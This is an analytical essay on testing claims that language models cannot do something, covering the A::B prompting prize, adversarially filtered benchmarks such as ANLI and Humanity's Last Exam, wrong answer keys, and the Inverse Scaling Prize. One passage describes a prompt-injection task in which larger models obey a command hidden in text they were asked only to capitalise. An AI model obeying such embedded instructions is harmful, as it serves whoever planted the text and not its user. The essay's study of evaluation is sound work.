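Leading models succeeded about 10% of the time at first, but entrants got past 90% within 48 hours, according to Smol AI's newsletter summary, *Anime pfp anon eclipses $10k A::B prompting challenge*. Taelin added a final update to his page, "The challenge has been beaten", and credited the winning prompt to a Twitter user called Bob.

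The second prize, for solving the 12 sequences at the lowest cost, went to an entrant called choltha, who spent $2.76 using Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's strongest model. The answers averaged about 1,300 tokens, a small fraction of what the rules allowed. Another entrant reported solving 11 of the 12 for $1.85 with the March 2023 version of GPT-4, but posted that result later and lost a dispute over what the deadline applied to. A model more than a year old could therefore already do what Taelin had said no GPT would ever do.

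Nobody had changed the models, so the early failures must have come largely from how they were prompted. choltha's prompt makes the model number every symbol, keep the numbers as symbols move, and go through the sequence pair by pair, recording what happens to each. The model can then find the next step by following a routine, and it is harder for it to drop or duplicate a symbol.

Others suspected that the notation made the puzzle harder for models. In *VictorTaelin prompt challenge*, cschubiner wrote #A as %A, so that symbols facing opposite ways looked more different, and had the model check each rule after applying it. A commenter on the prediction market page relabelled the symbols as A, B, C and D, added a few instructions, and reported that GPT-4 made only one mistake.

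A model's explanation of its own failure is weak evidence about the cause. While the contest was still open, Reshetnikov (2024) published an essay that Claude 3 Opus had generated about its repeated failures on the puzzle. One explanation it gave was that its architecture might be inherently limited. Within days, choltha won the second prize with the same model.

However, prompting can only bring out an ability that a model has, and it didn't work for every model. Choltha couldn't get Claude 3 Sonnet, a cheaper model from the same family, to solve 10 of the 12, although it sometimes got a sequence right. When someone else tried a quickly written prompt on two Mixtral models, they kept making replacements that the rules don't allow.

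### What a failed prompt can prove

The writer Gwern (2020) had warned about this problem four years earlier, telling users of GPT-3 that "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." A model can solve a problem if it does so reliably with any prompt, so after one prompt fails, another might still work. *GPT-3* (2020), a blog post on prompting the model to write fiction, also concludes that a failure proves only that the prompt didn't work. In a longer essay, Gwern compared this to giving a child an IQ test, which the child can easily fail on purpose but is unlikely to ace by accident.

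Gwern wanted critics to rule out four ordinary causes of failure before concluding that language models will never solve a problem: too little text in the model's context, a poor prompt, tokenization that hides relevant details, and bad luck in random sampling. He also advised having the model work in written steps. Taelin's first post did ask for a step-by-step solution, so that instruction alone wasn't enough.

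Taken literally, the principle overstates what models can do. A model that guesses on yes-or-no questions will be right half the time, so a few correct samples don't show that it can do the task. This isn't a problem for A::B, because a model couldn't get 45 of 50 sequences right by guessing.

A harder objection is that the prompt may supply some of the reasoning. The winning approach to the second prize gave Claude a detailed procedure that a person had worked out, which Taelin's rules allowed, and Claude only had to follow it. Taelin's original post, by contrast, gave the rules and one worked example, which he thought would be enough for a child. The contest therefore refuted the claim that these models can't carry out an unfamiliar procedure on sequences they haven't seen, but it didn't show that they could devise a reliable procedure themselves.

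The prize also deals well with Marcus and Davis's objection that nobody can know in advance which wording will work. Finding a good prompt took many attempts, but entrants then had to test that same prompt on new sequences without changing its wording.

Nobody can try all prompts, so any claim that a model lacks an ability still risks being impossible to test. A prize is a practical compromise. If many people had spent several days trying to win $10,000 and failed, that would have been fairly good evidence of a limit, though not proof. Looking at the model's probabilities instead of its sampled answers can also help. Gwern tested GPT-3 on parity, the task of telling whether a string of digits contains an odd or even number of ones. The model gave the two possible answers almost exactly equal probabilities however many examples he added, which is much better evidence of a missing ability than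 one wrong answer.

This complicates comparisons between a model and its successor. If a later model had answered Taelin's original prompt correctly, that alone would not have shown that it had gained a new ability, because GPT-4 could have solved the same puzzle with a better prompt. The successor might only have needed less help, which is still progress, but of a different kind.

### From seven symbols to 12, and then to 20

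The example in Taelin's first post had seven symbols, but the prize required 12. Taelin explained that he had meant the example only as an illustration, and admitted that GPTs could solve seven-symbol sequences. He pointed out that there are only about 16,000 of these, few enough to fit every solution in a prompt (though not in an 8,000-token prompt).

The change to 12 seems fair as test design, because the rules stay the same and memorising the answers becomes much harder. But it was also a concession, because the models turned out to be able to answer the original question, which Taelin had called proof that they couldn't reason.

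Before anyone won, Taelin also wrote that no GPT would ever solve a 20-symbol puzzle without running code, and that a win at 12 symbols wouldn't show that GPTs could solve the problem in general. He had chosen 12 partly to make a solution possible. Because he wrote this in advance, he can't fairly be accused of changing his standard after losing, but the $10,000 test also couldn't refute his broader claim.

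Sequences of 20 symbols should be harder than sequences of 12 because they generally take more steps. A sequence of n symbols can take up to n²/4 steps, which is 36 for 12 symbols and 100 for 20. Random sequences usually take far fewer, about six steps on average for 12 symbols and 13 for 20.

Suppose a prompt gets a model to solve 90% of 12-symbol sequences, and errors are equally likely at every step. The model must then get about 98.3% of steps right. With the same step accuracy, it would solve roughly 81% of 20-symbol sequences and only about 19% of sequences that took the full 100 steps. To solve 90% of typical 20-symbol sequences, it would need a step accuracy of about 99.2%, which means making half as many errors.

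We should therefore expect a model that can follow the rules but makes occasional mistakes to score lower at 20 symbols. The lower score would support Taelin's claim of a basic limit only if accuracy fell much faster than occasional mistakes would explain. The bracket shortcut weakens the claim further, because a solver using it needs only one pass through the sequence, however many swaps the rules would require.

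The comparison with people also changed. In the first post, Taelin described a puzzle for children and said that the average 15-year-old would beat the models. For 20 symbols, he wrote of what "a dedicated human" could do, and cited the human calculators of the Mathematical Tables Project, who multiplied 20-digit numbers with more than 99% accuracy. Nobody seems to have given children A::B sequences of either length, so the claim that they find the puzzle easy rests on Taelin's confidence.

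The 20-symbol prediction is a legitimate new test, but it is weaker than the original claim, which concerned a simple question and the ability to reason at all. Testing several lengths on both people and models would be more informative. A tester could then record the longest sequence that each new model solves 90% of the time, which would show gradual progress that a single pass mark would miss.

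### Reasoning models and generated puzzles

Published A::B scores for the reasoning models of 2025 and 2026 are hard to find. These models write out long working without special instructions, so they are unlikely to struggle with 12 symbols. They may well manage 20 with Taelin's original wording, as the prediction market required of GPT-5.

The most similar results come from other puzzles with formal rules. Petty et al. (2026) generated random grammars with up to 500 rules and asked models whether strings of up to 50 symbols obeyed them. Most of the models, which included OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, did well on small grammars and short strings. Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) published *REASONING GYM*, a set of more than 100 puzzle generators with adjustable difficulty, and found that leading models of the time struggled on the harder settings.

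Stojanovski and colleagues built their generators to train models as well as test them, which exposes a weakness in Taelin's design. Random sequences keep a model from memorising answers, but a developer can use the same kind of generator to train a model on A::B until it rarely makes a mistake. A later model could therefore pass because of a targeted fix. To check for this, a tester would have to change the rules as well as the sequences, for example by adding a third letter or making some unlike pairs vanish.

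## Questions kept because current models failed them, from ANLI to Humanity's Last Exam

Taelin had to guess which puzzle language models would never solve, and he guessed wrong. Test makers can avoid guessing by trying every question on a current model first. A person writes a question and an answer key, and the model answers the question. If the model's answer matches the key, the test maker discards the question. Otherwise, other people check the key, and the test maker keeps the question if they agree that the key is correct.

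This filtering produces what Marcus was asked for in 2023, a list of questions that a named model gets wrong, but with thousands of items instead of 15. The filter also affects the scores, and some of its effects can be mistaken for properties of the models.

### Adversarial NLI

Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) used this method in *Adversarial NLI* to build a test of natural language inference, usually called ANLI. A model reads a short passage and decides whether a statement about it is definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither.

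The researchers hired writers through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Each writer received a passage and one of the three labels, and had to write a statement that fitted the label but fooled the model. After each attempt, the writer saw the probability the model gave each label. Writers could try five times per passage in the first round and ten times in later rounds, and they earned a bonus if they fooled the model and other people confirmed the label. Two people checked each statement that fooled the model, and a third broke ties.

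In one passage, a goose ran onto a rugby pitch during a match and left as the crowd chanted its name. The statement is that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name. This is definitely correct, but the model chose "neither". The writer suspected that the word "believed" made the statement look uncertain.

After each round, Nie and colleagues trained a stronger model, partly on the new statements, and had the writers try to fool it. The researchers used BERT, a 2018 Google model, in the first round. In the other two, they used several copies of RoBERTa, a stronger model from Facebook, and picked one at random for each attempt.

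| Round | Filter model | Attempts that exposed a confirmed mistake | Average tries per passage | Filter model's test score | RoBERTa's score after training on all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT | 18.3% | 3.4 | 0% | 73.8% |
| 2 | RoBERTa | 8.1% | 6.4 | 19.3% | 48.9% |
| 3 | RoBERTa, retrained | 8.6% | 6.4 | 20.4% | 44.4% |

BERT's zero in the first round, below the 33% expected from random guessing, doesn't measure its ability, because the test contains only statements that had already fooled it. The effort needed to find each mistake is much better evidence of progress. Writers exposed a confirmed mistake in 18% of their attempts against BERT but in only 8% against RoBERTa, which took nearly twice as many tries per passage. The rate rose slightly in the third round, probably because the texts were more varied and included news, fiction and court transcripts. On Wikipedia passages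 alone, it fell to 6.9%. Marcus gave no such counts for his image prompts.

Training on the collected statements raised RoBERTa's scores, but a successor that has trained on statements written to fool models can't be fairly tested on more of them. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, tested a range of models trained only on ordinary inference data. On the first round, about half did no better than chance, while the stronger ones scored clearly above it. On the other two rounds, only the largest versions of DeBERTa, a newer Microsoft model, beat chance. Two years of progress had therefore brought only limited gains on ANLI for models without special training.

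Models solved other filtered tests much faster. *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (2021), a survey, gives the example of SWAG, a commonsense test from 2018. Most models failed it when it came out, but BERT more or less solved it soon afterwards. Filtering guarantees that a test is hard for the model used to filter it, and probably for similar ones, but the test may be easy for a new kind of model.

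Nie and colleagues' answer to this was to collect another round of questions whenever models caught up. *Dynabench* (2021) describes a public web platform built on that idea, where people keep writing new questions to challenge the best current models in several language tasks. A tester who does this searches for new failures in every successor instead of replaying old questions.

### Why the filter model does worse than its rivals

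On MNLI, an ordinary inference test, RoBERTa beat BERT by about four points after the same training. But BERT did better on the second and third rounds of ANLI, scoring 29% on both, while RoBERTa scored 25% and 22%. The question writers had spent those rounds looking for RoBERTa's weaknesses, which differ somewhat from BERT's.

Phang and colleagues tested how general this effect is. They automatically filtered four existing test sets, using each of 18 models in turn. For each filter model, they trained many simple classifiers to answer the questions from the model's internal representation of the text, then removed every question that most of the classifiers got right. They then tested all 18 models on the remaining questions.

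Stronger filters made the tests harder for nearly every model. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on MNLI before filtering, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest version of DeBERTa. The ranking of the models also changed with the choice of filter. Every model dropped several places on the test it had filtered, except the weakest models, which were already near the bottom. Some of the other changes in rank were probably noise, since all the scores on the hardest versions of MNLI were between about 35% and 45%, close enough for a few questions to change the order.

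Suppose two models each answer 80% of questions correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. If a tester keeps only the questions that the first model failed, the second will get 80% of them right and look much better, although the two are equally good overall. This would happen even if each model always repeated its own answer when asked the same question again, so the effect is separate from regression to the mean. Real models share many mistakes, which makes the effect smaller, but any list of GPT-4's failures will exaggerate GPT-5's improvement to some extent. Phang and colleagues advise against judging a test's difficulty by the score of the model that filtered it. They also suggest filtering with several models, although this costs more.

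### When repeated rounds stop helping

Dynabench's developers hoped repeated rounds would lead to better models faster. In *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022) asked how far this could go in principle. They generously assumed that a perfect model exists, that all the answer keys are right, and that writers can find every kind of mistake the current model makes. Each new model trains on a mixture of the original data and the mistakes of all earlier models, and gets at most a share ε of that mixture wrong. At the end, all the models vote on each answer.

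If ε = 1%, the first model is wrong in 1% of cases. Half of the second model's training data consists of the first model's mistakes. Since the second model gets at most 1% of its training data wrong, it can repeat at most 2% of those mistakes, so both models are wrong in at most 0.02% of cases. The same reasoning gives limits of 0.03% for the first and third models and 0.06% for the second and third. A majority vote is wrong only when at least two of the three models are, which happens in at most 0.11% of cases. In general, the error falls from ε to a small multiple of ε², provided that the original data resemble the cases that matter.

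More rounds may not reduce the error further. Shirali and colleagues proved that, for any number of rounds and any way of weighting the data and the votes, there are cases where the error stays at ε²/8 or above. As mistakes from more rounds enter the mixture, each batch becomes a smaller part of it, so a new model can repeat old mistakes and still get 99% of the mixture right. The theorem covers only the worst case, but the error also levelled off above zero in simulations with an image test and a language inference test. A design in which three groups of three models vote can reduce the error to the order of ε³, but it requires nine rounds of writing.

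The result applies better to a developer who keeps patching the same model with its latest published failures, because the theory holds ε fixed, as if every round used an equally capable learner. GPT-5 differs from GPT-4 in much more than the mistakes it was trained to correct, so the result doesn't predict that language models will stop improving.

Shirali and colleagues also dropped the assumption that every answer key is right. If the share of cases with random keys is larger than ε, they come to make up a substantial part of the data, because no model can learn a random key and writers keep finding the same cases and adding them back.

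### Humanity's Last Exam

By 2024, leading models scored above 90% on the knowledge test MMLU. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) created *Humanity's Last Exam* to replace it with questions at the limits of expert knowledge. The project came from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the data company Scale AI. Nearly 1,000 specialists contributed, attracted by co-authorship and a $500,000 prize pool. One question is how many pairs of tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports.

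Questions could go forward to review for Humanity's Last Exam only if GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 all answered them incorrectly. Two other versions of o1 also had to fail any question without images. For multiple-choice questions, one model could be right, to allow for a lucky guess. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, of which about 13,000 passed. Reviewers with graduate degrees then helped to improve and select the questions, and the public exam now has 2,500.

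| Model | Used as a filter? | Score without tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 2.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | 4.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Yes | 4.6% |
| o1 | Yes | 8.0% |
| Grok 2 | No | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (text questions only) | No | 8.5% |
| o3-mini (text questions only) | No | 13.4% |

Phan and colleagues acknowledged that these low scores were partly by design but also presented them as evidence of a large gap between models and experts. The four filter models' scores are hardly evidence of anything, because they would have been close to zero if the models always repeated their answers, and the few points above zero come from random variation and lucky guesses. The number of rejected questions is more informative. At least one model answered correctly in roughly 57,000 of the 70,000 attempts, even though specialists were trying to write questions that no model could answer.

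Filtering may also have affected the comparison between models. On the text questions, o3-mini scored 13.4% and o1 scored 7.8%, which may partly be because o1 had already failed every question. The effect can't have been large for every model, because Grok 2 wasn't used to filter the questions and still did about as badly as GPT-4o.

Phan and colleagues also asked each model how confident it was in its answers, and found calibration errors (roughly, the gap between confidence and accuracy) of 73 to 89 points. They took this as a sign that models make things up. Today's models may well be overconfident, but the filter would have produced errors of this size even if they weren't. Suppose a model is 90% confident on each of 1,000 questions and gets 900 right, which is perfect calibration. The filter removes those 900 and keeps the 100 it got wrong. If the model gives the same answers again,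 it will be 90% confident and never right, an error of 90 points.

#### Scores since the launch

In early 2025 Phan and colleagues thought it plausible that a model would pass 50% on Humanity's Last Exam by the end of that year. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026) reports that the record was still 48.4% on 12 February 2026, held by Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think.

Scores then passed 50% within months. In June, R&D World (2026) collected the developers' own figures. Without tools, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 41.4%, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 49.8% and Claude Mythos 5 scored 59.0%. With tools such as web search, they scored 52.2%, 57.9% and 64.5%. Anthropic later reported 60.9% without tools and 65.0% with them for Claude Fable 5.1, according to a table reproduced by the software company Vellum. Scores with tools are harder to interpret because the questions are public and a model might find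 discussion of them online.

The top score on Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard is lower, at 54.8%, give or take about two points. Testing conditions explain some differences of this size. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic reported 57.8% without tools, while the independent tester Artificial Analysis lists 55.5% for a version that could hand questions to Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives 53% and says the model refused 9% of the questions. If the refusals counted as wrong answers, the model got 58% of the questions it answered right.

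Humanity's Last Exam is also easy to confuse with similarly named tests, whose scores aren't interchangeable with its own. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists the exam among its older tests and uses HLE-Diamond in its main index. Scale Labs describes HLE-Rolling, an updated version with some harder questions.

The exam works as a very large replay of the filter models' failures, because those models failed nearly all the questions at submission. The share of these failures that persists in a later model is therefore roughly 100% minus that model's score. For Fable 5.1 the share is about 39%, so most of the failures no longer persist. Regression to the mean can explain only a few points of the change, since the filter models scored between 3% and 8% when retested.

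Developers have had the public questions since January 2025, so contamination might explain more of the improvement in scores. To check for this, the organisers keep a private set of questions that no model should have seen in training. But Scale Labs doesn't publish any scores on the private set, so outsiders can't compare them with the public scores.

#### ZeroBench

ZeroBench, which Jonathan Roberts and colleagues released in February 2025, took filtering to its limit. All 20 models tested scored zero on its 100 difficult questions about images. A zero is uninformative for a model that helped to select the questions. For any other model, it suggests that the true success rate on such questions is probably below 3%. These questions cannot rank models that all score zero, so Roberts and colleagues added 334 easier subquestions on which the models' scores could differ.

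### How filtering collects wrong keys

If a question's answer key is wrong, a model that gives the right answer will fail the question. The filter then keeps the question, because it can't distinguish a model's mistake from a mistake in the key.

Suppose a share w of the submitted questions have wrong keys, and models solve a share s of the rest. If models never happen to match a wrong key, the share of wrong keys among the surviving questions is

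w / (w + (1 − w)(1 − s))

With w at 5% and s at 90%, every 1,000 submissions include 50 questions with wrong keys, all of which survive. Models fail 95 of the 950 sound questions. The test therefore has 145 questions, and about a third of them (34%) have wrong keys. The problem grows as models improve:

| Sound questions that models solve | Wrong keys among surviving questions |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
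| 50% | 10% |
| 80% | 21% |
| 90% | 34% |
| 95% | 51% |
| 99% | 84% |

Checking the surviving questions helps, but the checkers have to be very accurate. In the example with 145 questions, they would have to catch nine out of ten wrong keys, without rejecting any sound questions, just to bring the share of wrong keys back down to the original 5%.

ANLI shows the same pattern. In the first round, the checkers failed to confirm the writer's label for 38% of the statements that BERT had apparently got wrong. With the stronger RoBERTa, the figure rose to 51%. Some of these statements were ambiguous rather than mislabelled, but without the checks, about half of RoBERTa's apparent mistakes would have been doubtful. Phang and colleagues also found that filtering with stronger models selected more questions on which human labellers had disagreed.

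Checking was much harder for Humanity's Last Exam, because few people know enough about subjects such as hummingbird tendons to catch a mistake. Phan and colleagues didn't expect reviewers to verify a full solution if that took more than five minutes. Contributors also stood to gain money and co-authorship, and a question could beat the models simply because its answer key was wrong. About 19% of attempts passed the filter, so if 5% of all attempts had wrong keys and all of those passed, they would make up about 27% of the questions that remained before any human review.

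Published audits have found similar rates. FutureHouse, which develops AI agents for scientific research, used human experts and one of its own agents to check the exam's chemistry and biology answers against the literature. It judged about 29% to be incorrect or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that the audit covered 321 text-only questions. The literature supported about half the answers and directly contradicted about 30%, and the verdict on the remaining 20% depended on interpretation. Ríos attributes the errors to the rule that leading models had to fail each question.

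Phan and colleagues ran their own audits, in which several experts reviewed each question and its author could reply. They estimated that experts disagree with 15.4% of the answer keys in the public exam, and about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. When one dissenting expert was enough to count against a question, the figure for those three subjects rose to 25%, close to FutureHouse's. They argued, fairly, that a single reviewer can easily miss an obscure paper that supports the key. But letting authors defend their own questions probably lowers the estimate. The true rate in these subjects may well lie between 18% and 30%. The estimate for the whole exam comes from a sample of only 200 questions, so it could easily be five percentage points too high or too low.

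Live Science reports that human experts score around 90% in their own fields. That figure is hard to reconcile with experts disputing 15% of the answer keys, so it is at best a rough human baseline.

Wrong answer keys also limit how high a model can legitimately score. If 15.4% of the keys are wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would score about 85%, and Fable 5.1's 60.9% would mean it solved 72% of the questions with correct keys. A score well above 85% would suggest that a model had learned the keys, including the wrong ones.

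Under the same assumption, wrong answer keys account for about 39% of Fable 5.1's remaining failures. The items that every model failed were the most useful of Marcus and Davis's commonsense prompts, because anyone could check the answers. On an expert exam, such items are also the ones whose answer keys most need checking.

A test can avoid relying on answers that only a few specialists can verify by using questions that anyone can check. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) contains 544 easy prompts, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. It uses tasks on which a failure by a leading model would be surprising, grouped into families of four similar prompts. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. But when a model had to get all four prompts in a family right, the average fell to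 86%, so the test still reveals real weaknesses. Almost three-quarters of the wrong answers across all the models tested involved visual perception.

### Letting models search for failures

Paying people to find mistakes becomes more expensive as mistakes become rarer, so researchers have begun to give the job to models. *Evaluation-as-Search* (2026) describes a system that questions an AI meeting assistant about transcripts and uses the results to decide what to ask next. It found 2.5 times as many failures per question as random probing and produced 124 questions that every assistant tested got wrong. The paper calls these failures independent of model capability, but all the assistants were OpenAI models, so models from other developers might do better on them.

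A tester could run the same search on a model and its successor and compare the failures per question. The searching model would have to stay the same, since a better searcher could find more failures even if the successor had improved.

Automated search can also collect questions with wrong answer keys. *ProbeLLM* (2026), which presents another search system, lists unchecked model-written test questions among the main weaknesses of earlier work. Marking errors can also make correct answers look like failures. *PQR* (2026) generates realistic customer questions that expose failures in shopping assistants, and uses three models as judges. When human experts marked a sample of the same answers, they agreed with about 78% of the failures that the judges had identified, which would make more than one in five of the reported failures a false alarm.

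*ProbeAgent* (2026) goes further towards identifying classes of failure. It tests AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks. When an agent fails a task, the system proposes an explanation, builds new tasks that should produce the same error, and runs the agent on them. If the agent succeeds, the explanation was probably wrong or too broad. Across 22 agent set-ups and 10 benchmarks, this produced 1,244 explained failures, which the system sorted into 536 types. Marcus and Davis had inferred each of their six classes of failure from a handful of examples. With a procedure like this, they could have tested whether GPT-3's mistake about the grape juice came from poor biological reasoning or, say, a tendency to end stories dramatically.

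## Failures predicted to last because of how models are trained

A filter can collect thousands of questions that one model gets wrong, but it gives no reason to expect the next model to get them wrong too. A critic answering the 2023 request needed such a reason, and one could come from how developers train language models. If the training causes a failure, the failure should last as long as developers keep training models that way, and more of the same training might make it worse.

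Two research programmes worked from this idea. The Inverse Scaling Prize paid people to find tasks on which larger models do worse. *Embers of Autoregression* used the way models are trained to predict which kinds of answers they should have difficulty producing, then tested those predictions.

### A prize for tasks that larger models do worse on

When developers train a larger network on more text with more computing power, the model gets better at predicting text and usually at other tasks too. *Inverse scaling* is when performance on a task gets worse as the model gets better at predicting text. This could happen because people's writing is full of clichés, mistakes and prejudices. A better predictor reproduces them more faithfully, which hurts its performance on any task where the right answer differs from what people usually write.

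McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues ran a public contest to find such tasks, with a prize pool of $250,000, and describe it in *Inverse Scaling* (2023). Entrants had to submit at least 300 questions with answers, explain why the task mattered, and show how GPT-3 models of different sizes scored. The organisers then tried the entries on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, so a task that exploited a quirk of GPT-3 was unlikely to win.

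They also hired people to answer a sample of questions from each winning task, and their answers matched the answer key at least 98% of the time. This check was essential because wrong keys alone can produce inverse scaling. For example, swapping all the answers in the key to an easy true-or-false test would give better models lower scores.

The contest drew 99 entries over two rounds. Eleven won third prizes of $5,000 each. Nobody won a second prize or the $100,000 grand prize, largely because no entry showed convincingly that its failure would matter in the real world. McKenzie and colleagues sorted the winners by suspected cause:

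| Suspected cause | Winning tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The model follows familiar text instead of the instructions | 4 | Told to redefine π as 462, it still gives 3 as the first digit |
| The model imitates mistakes that people make in writing | 1 | It rejects a valid logical argument that people often get wrong |
| The model does an easier task that resembles the real one | 4 | Asked what a beagle is not, it answers "dog" |
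| The model picks up a misleading pattern from correct examples in the prompt | 2 | It judges a bet by whether it paid off |

In Memo Trap, one of the four tasks about familiar text, the model has to finish a well-known quotation with a different last word. One prompt contains an instruction to write a quote ending in "heavy", followed by "Absence makes the heart grow". The organisers counted the item as correct if the model gave "heavy" a higher probability than "fonder". This scoring avoids the randomness of sampling, which affected many of the commonsense prompts, but it also prevents the model from working through the problem in writing. Small models scored around the 50% expected from guessing. Larger models, which had presumably memorised the quotations better, mostly did worse.

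In Hindsight Neglect, the prompt describes ten bets and correctly labels each as a good or bad decision. All the good bets won money and all the bad ones lost it. The final question breaks this pattern. David had a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of winning $5, took the bet and won. Such a bet loses $46.70 on average, so taking it was a bad decision. A model that has learned from the examples to judge bets by their outcomes will answer that it was a good one. Small models did about as well as random guessing, while many larger ones picked up the misleading pattern and did worse.

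### When the curves turned upward

Larger models soon reversed many of the contest's results. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested Google's PaLM models on the 11 winning tasks. The largest PaLM model took about five times as much computing to train as any model in the contest. As model size increased, scores kept falling on only four tasks. They rose throughout on one task, and fell and then rose on the other six, a pattern Wei and colleagues call *U-shaped scaling*.

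The table gives the scores on four of the tasks for PaLM models with 1, 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), along with what McKenzie and colleagues report for GPT-4.

| Task | 1B | 8B | 62B | 540B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight Neglect | 47% | 20% | 45% | 88% | 100% |
| Modus Tollens (the logical argument) | 100% | 0% | 58% | 76% | Nearly perfect |
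| Memo Trap | 55% | 34% | 31% | 40% | Below chance |
| Redefine (symbols such as π) | 72% | 65% | 57% | 44% | Not reported |

Wei and colleagues suggest that each task contains an easier "distractor" task. Small models can do neither, medium-sized models can do only the distractor, and large ones can ignore it and do what the prompt asks. A little algebra shows how this produces a U. Suppose that on a question with two options, a model does the real task with probability t, does the distractor (and so answers wrongly) with probability d, and otherwise guesses. Its accuracy is

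t + (1 − t − d)/2 = ½ + (t − d)/2

The score falls as long as d grows faster than t, even if the model is getting better at the real task. It rises once t grows faster than d. On Hindsight Neglect, a score of 20% means that d exceeded t by 0.6, so the 8-billion-parameter model must have been following the misleading pattern on at least 60% of questions. On this account, a falling score can mean that a model is partway to learning the task. Wei and colleagues offer this explanation as speculation and didn't test it.

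The term "U-shaped" fits some of these curves loosely, since the largest PaLM model beat the smallest on only two of the six tasks. Size alone can't explain the upturns. The 62-billion-parameter PaLM model took about half as much computing to train as DeepMind's Chinchilla, yet it got 58% on Modus Tollens when the larger models of every other series in the contest were near zero. Something else about PaLM, perhaps its training text, must have helped.

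Modus Tollens is also weaker evidence of inverse scaling than its steep drop in accuracy suggests. In one item, the premises are that if John has a pet then John has a dog, and that John doesn't have a dog. The question is whether it follows that John doesn't have a pet. It does, and the correct answer to all 1,236 questions is "Yes". The smallest models probably scored 100% because they tended to say yes to everything. Accuracy fell to zero as larger models switched to "No". Their answers were wrong, but the drop doesn't show that they lost an ability to reason.

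Changing the prompt also made a large difference. When Wei and colleagues added a single worked example, performance no longer fell steadily with model size on any of the four remaining tasks. When the example also showed step-by-step reasoning, the largest model's score on Memo Trap rose from 40% to 82%, and even the smallest model got nearly everything right on Modus Tollens.

#### The winning tasks as a list for GPT-4

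Suppose a critic had predicted in 2022 that GPT-3's successors would still fail the winning tasks. McKenzie and colleagues had GPT-4 results for six of them, five through private correspondence and one from OpenAI's own report. GPT-4 did well on four, had mixed results on another, and failed only Memo Trap, where it scored below every GPT-3 model. The critic's prediction would therefore have failed by the standard of the 2023 request. This isn't a clean test, since OpenAI may have published the Hindsight Neglect result because it was good. But the trends poorly predicted how the next few models would perform, even though the contest had covered models whose training computation varied more than 100,000-fold.

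The suspected causes look more useful than the trends for predicting which failures will last. McKenzie and colleagues argue that models should eventually become able to ignore a distractor or a misleading set of examples, so performance on those tasks should recover. They were less sure about tasks where the instructions conflict with familiar text, since a larger model may learn to pay more attention to the prompt but will also know the familiar text better. Memo Trap fits this reasoning. But they wrote the argument after seeing the PaLM and GPT-4 results, so it is closer to an explanation than a prediction.

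McKenzie and colleagues' clearest forecast concerned *prompt injection*, in which text that a model is supposed to process contains instructions of its own. In the winning task, the model has to capitalise sentences and ignore any commands in them, and one sentence is a command to list the Seven Dwarves. Small models couldn't capitalise the sentences. Somewhat larger ones could, but still larger ones started to obey the command instead. McKenzie and colleagues expected this kind of failure to continue because training doesn't teach models to separate a user's instructions from the other text they receive. They added that developers could reduce the problem by marking the different parts of the prompt during training.

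### Tasks that get worse with longer reasoning

Since 2024 developers have also improved models by letting them reason for longer before they answer, but longer reasoning might backfire in the same way. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) first tried nine of the prize tasks on Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. Scores mostly stayed level or rose as the models reasoned for longer. All three models got more than 98% on Modus Tollens. On Memo Trap, longer reasoning helped the OpenAI models, but Claude Sonnet 4 did worse with reasoning than without it.

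Gema and colleagues then designed new tasks to expose the problem. In the simplest, the model reads that you have an apple and an orange, along with some irrelevant statements about probabilities, and must answer how many fruits you have. The answer is always two. Claude Opus 4 got almost every question right without reasoning, but only 85% to 90% when it reasoned at length. The drop occurred only when the irrelevant material looked relevant to a calculation. When the researchers used philosophical remarks about fruit instead, accuracy hardly changed.

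The researchers varied the length of the reasoning in two ways. In one experiment they asked for more or less reasoning, so any change in accuracy was an effect of the request. In the other they let the model decide, collected five answers to each question, and compared the shorter ones with the longer ones. With five distracting statements, the accuracy of DeepSeek's R1 fell from 70% on its shortest answers to 30% on its longest. But a confused model may well reason for longer, so confusion could explain both the length and the mistakes. R1 showed no such fall when the researchers set the length. The result for Claude Opus 4 is stronger because it appeared in both experiments.

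A variant of the counting task is closer to Memo Trap. It mentions a room of people with a 50.7% chance that two share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are. The answer is one, but models often recognised the famous birthday problem and started on its complicated solution. Adding irrelevant statements helped o3, apparently because they made the birthday problem harder to recognise.

These results show that more reasoning doesn't always help, but they give little reason to think that any particular failure will last in later models. Claude models were easily distracted, while OpenAI's resisted distraction but were misled by familiar problems, so the weaknesses seem to depend on the details of each developer's training. Gema and colleagues also designed their tasks to find failures, and they saw no comparable decline on ordinary school arithmetic.

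### Predicting which answers will be hard

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) first predicted failures from how language models are trained, then looked for them. Most of that training is autoregression, which means predicting each word from the words before it. They therefore predicted that models would do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even on tasks where likelihood should make no difference.

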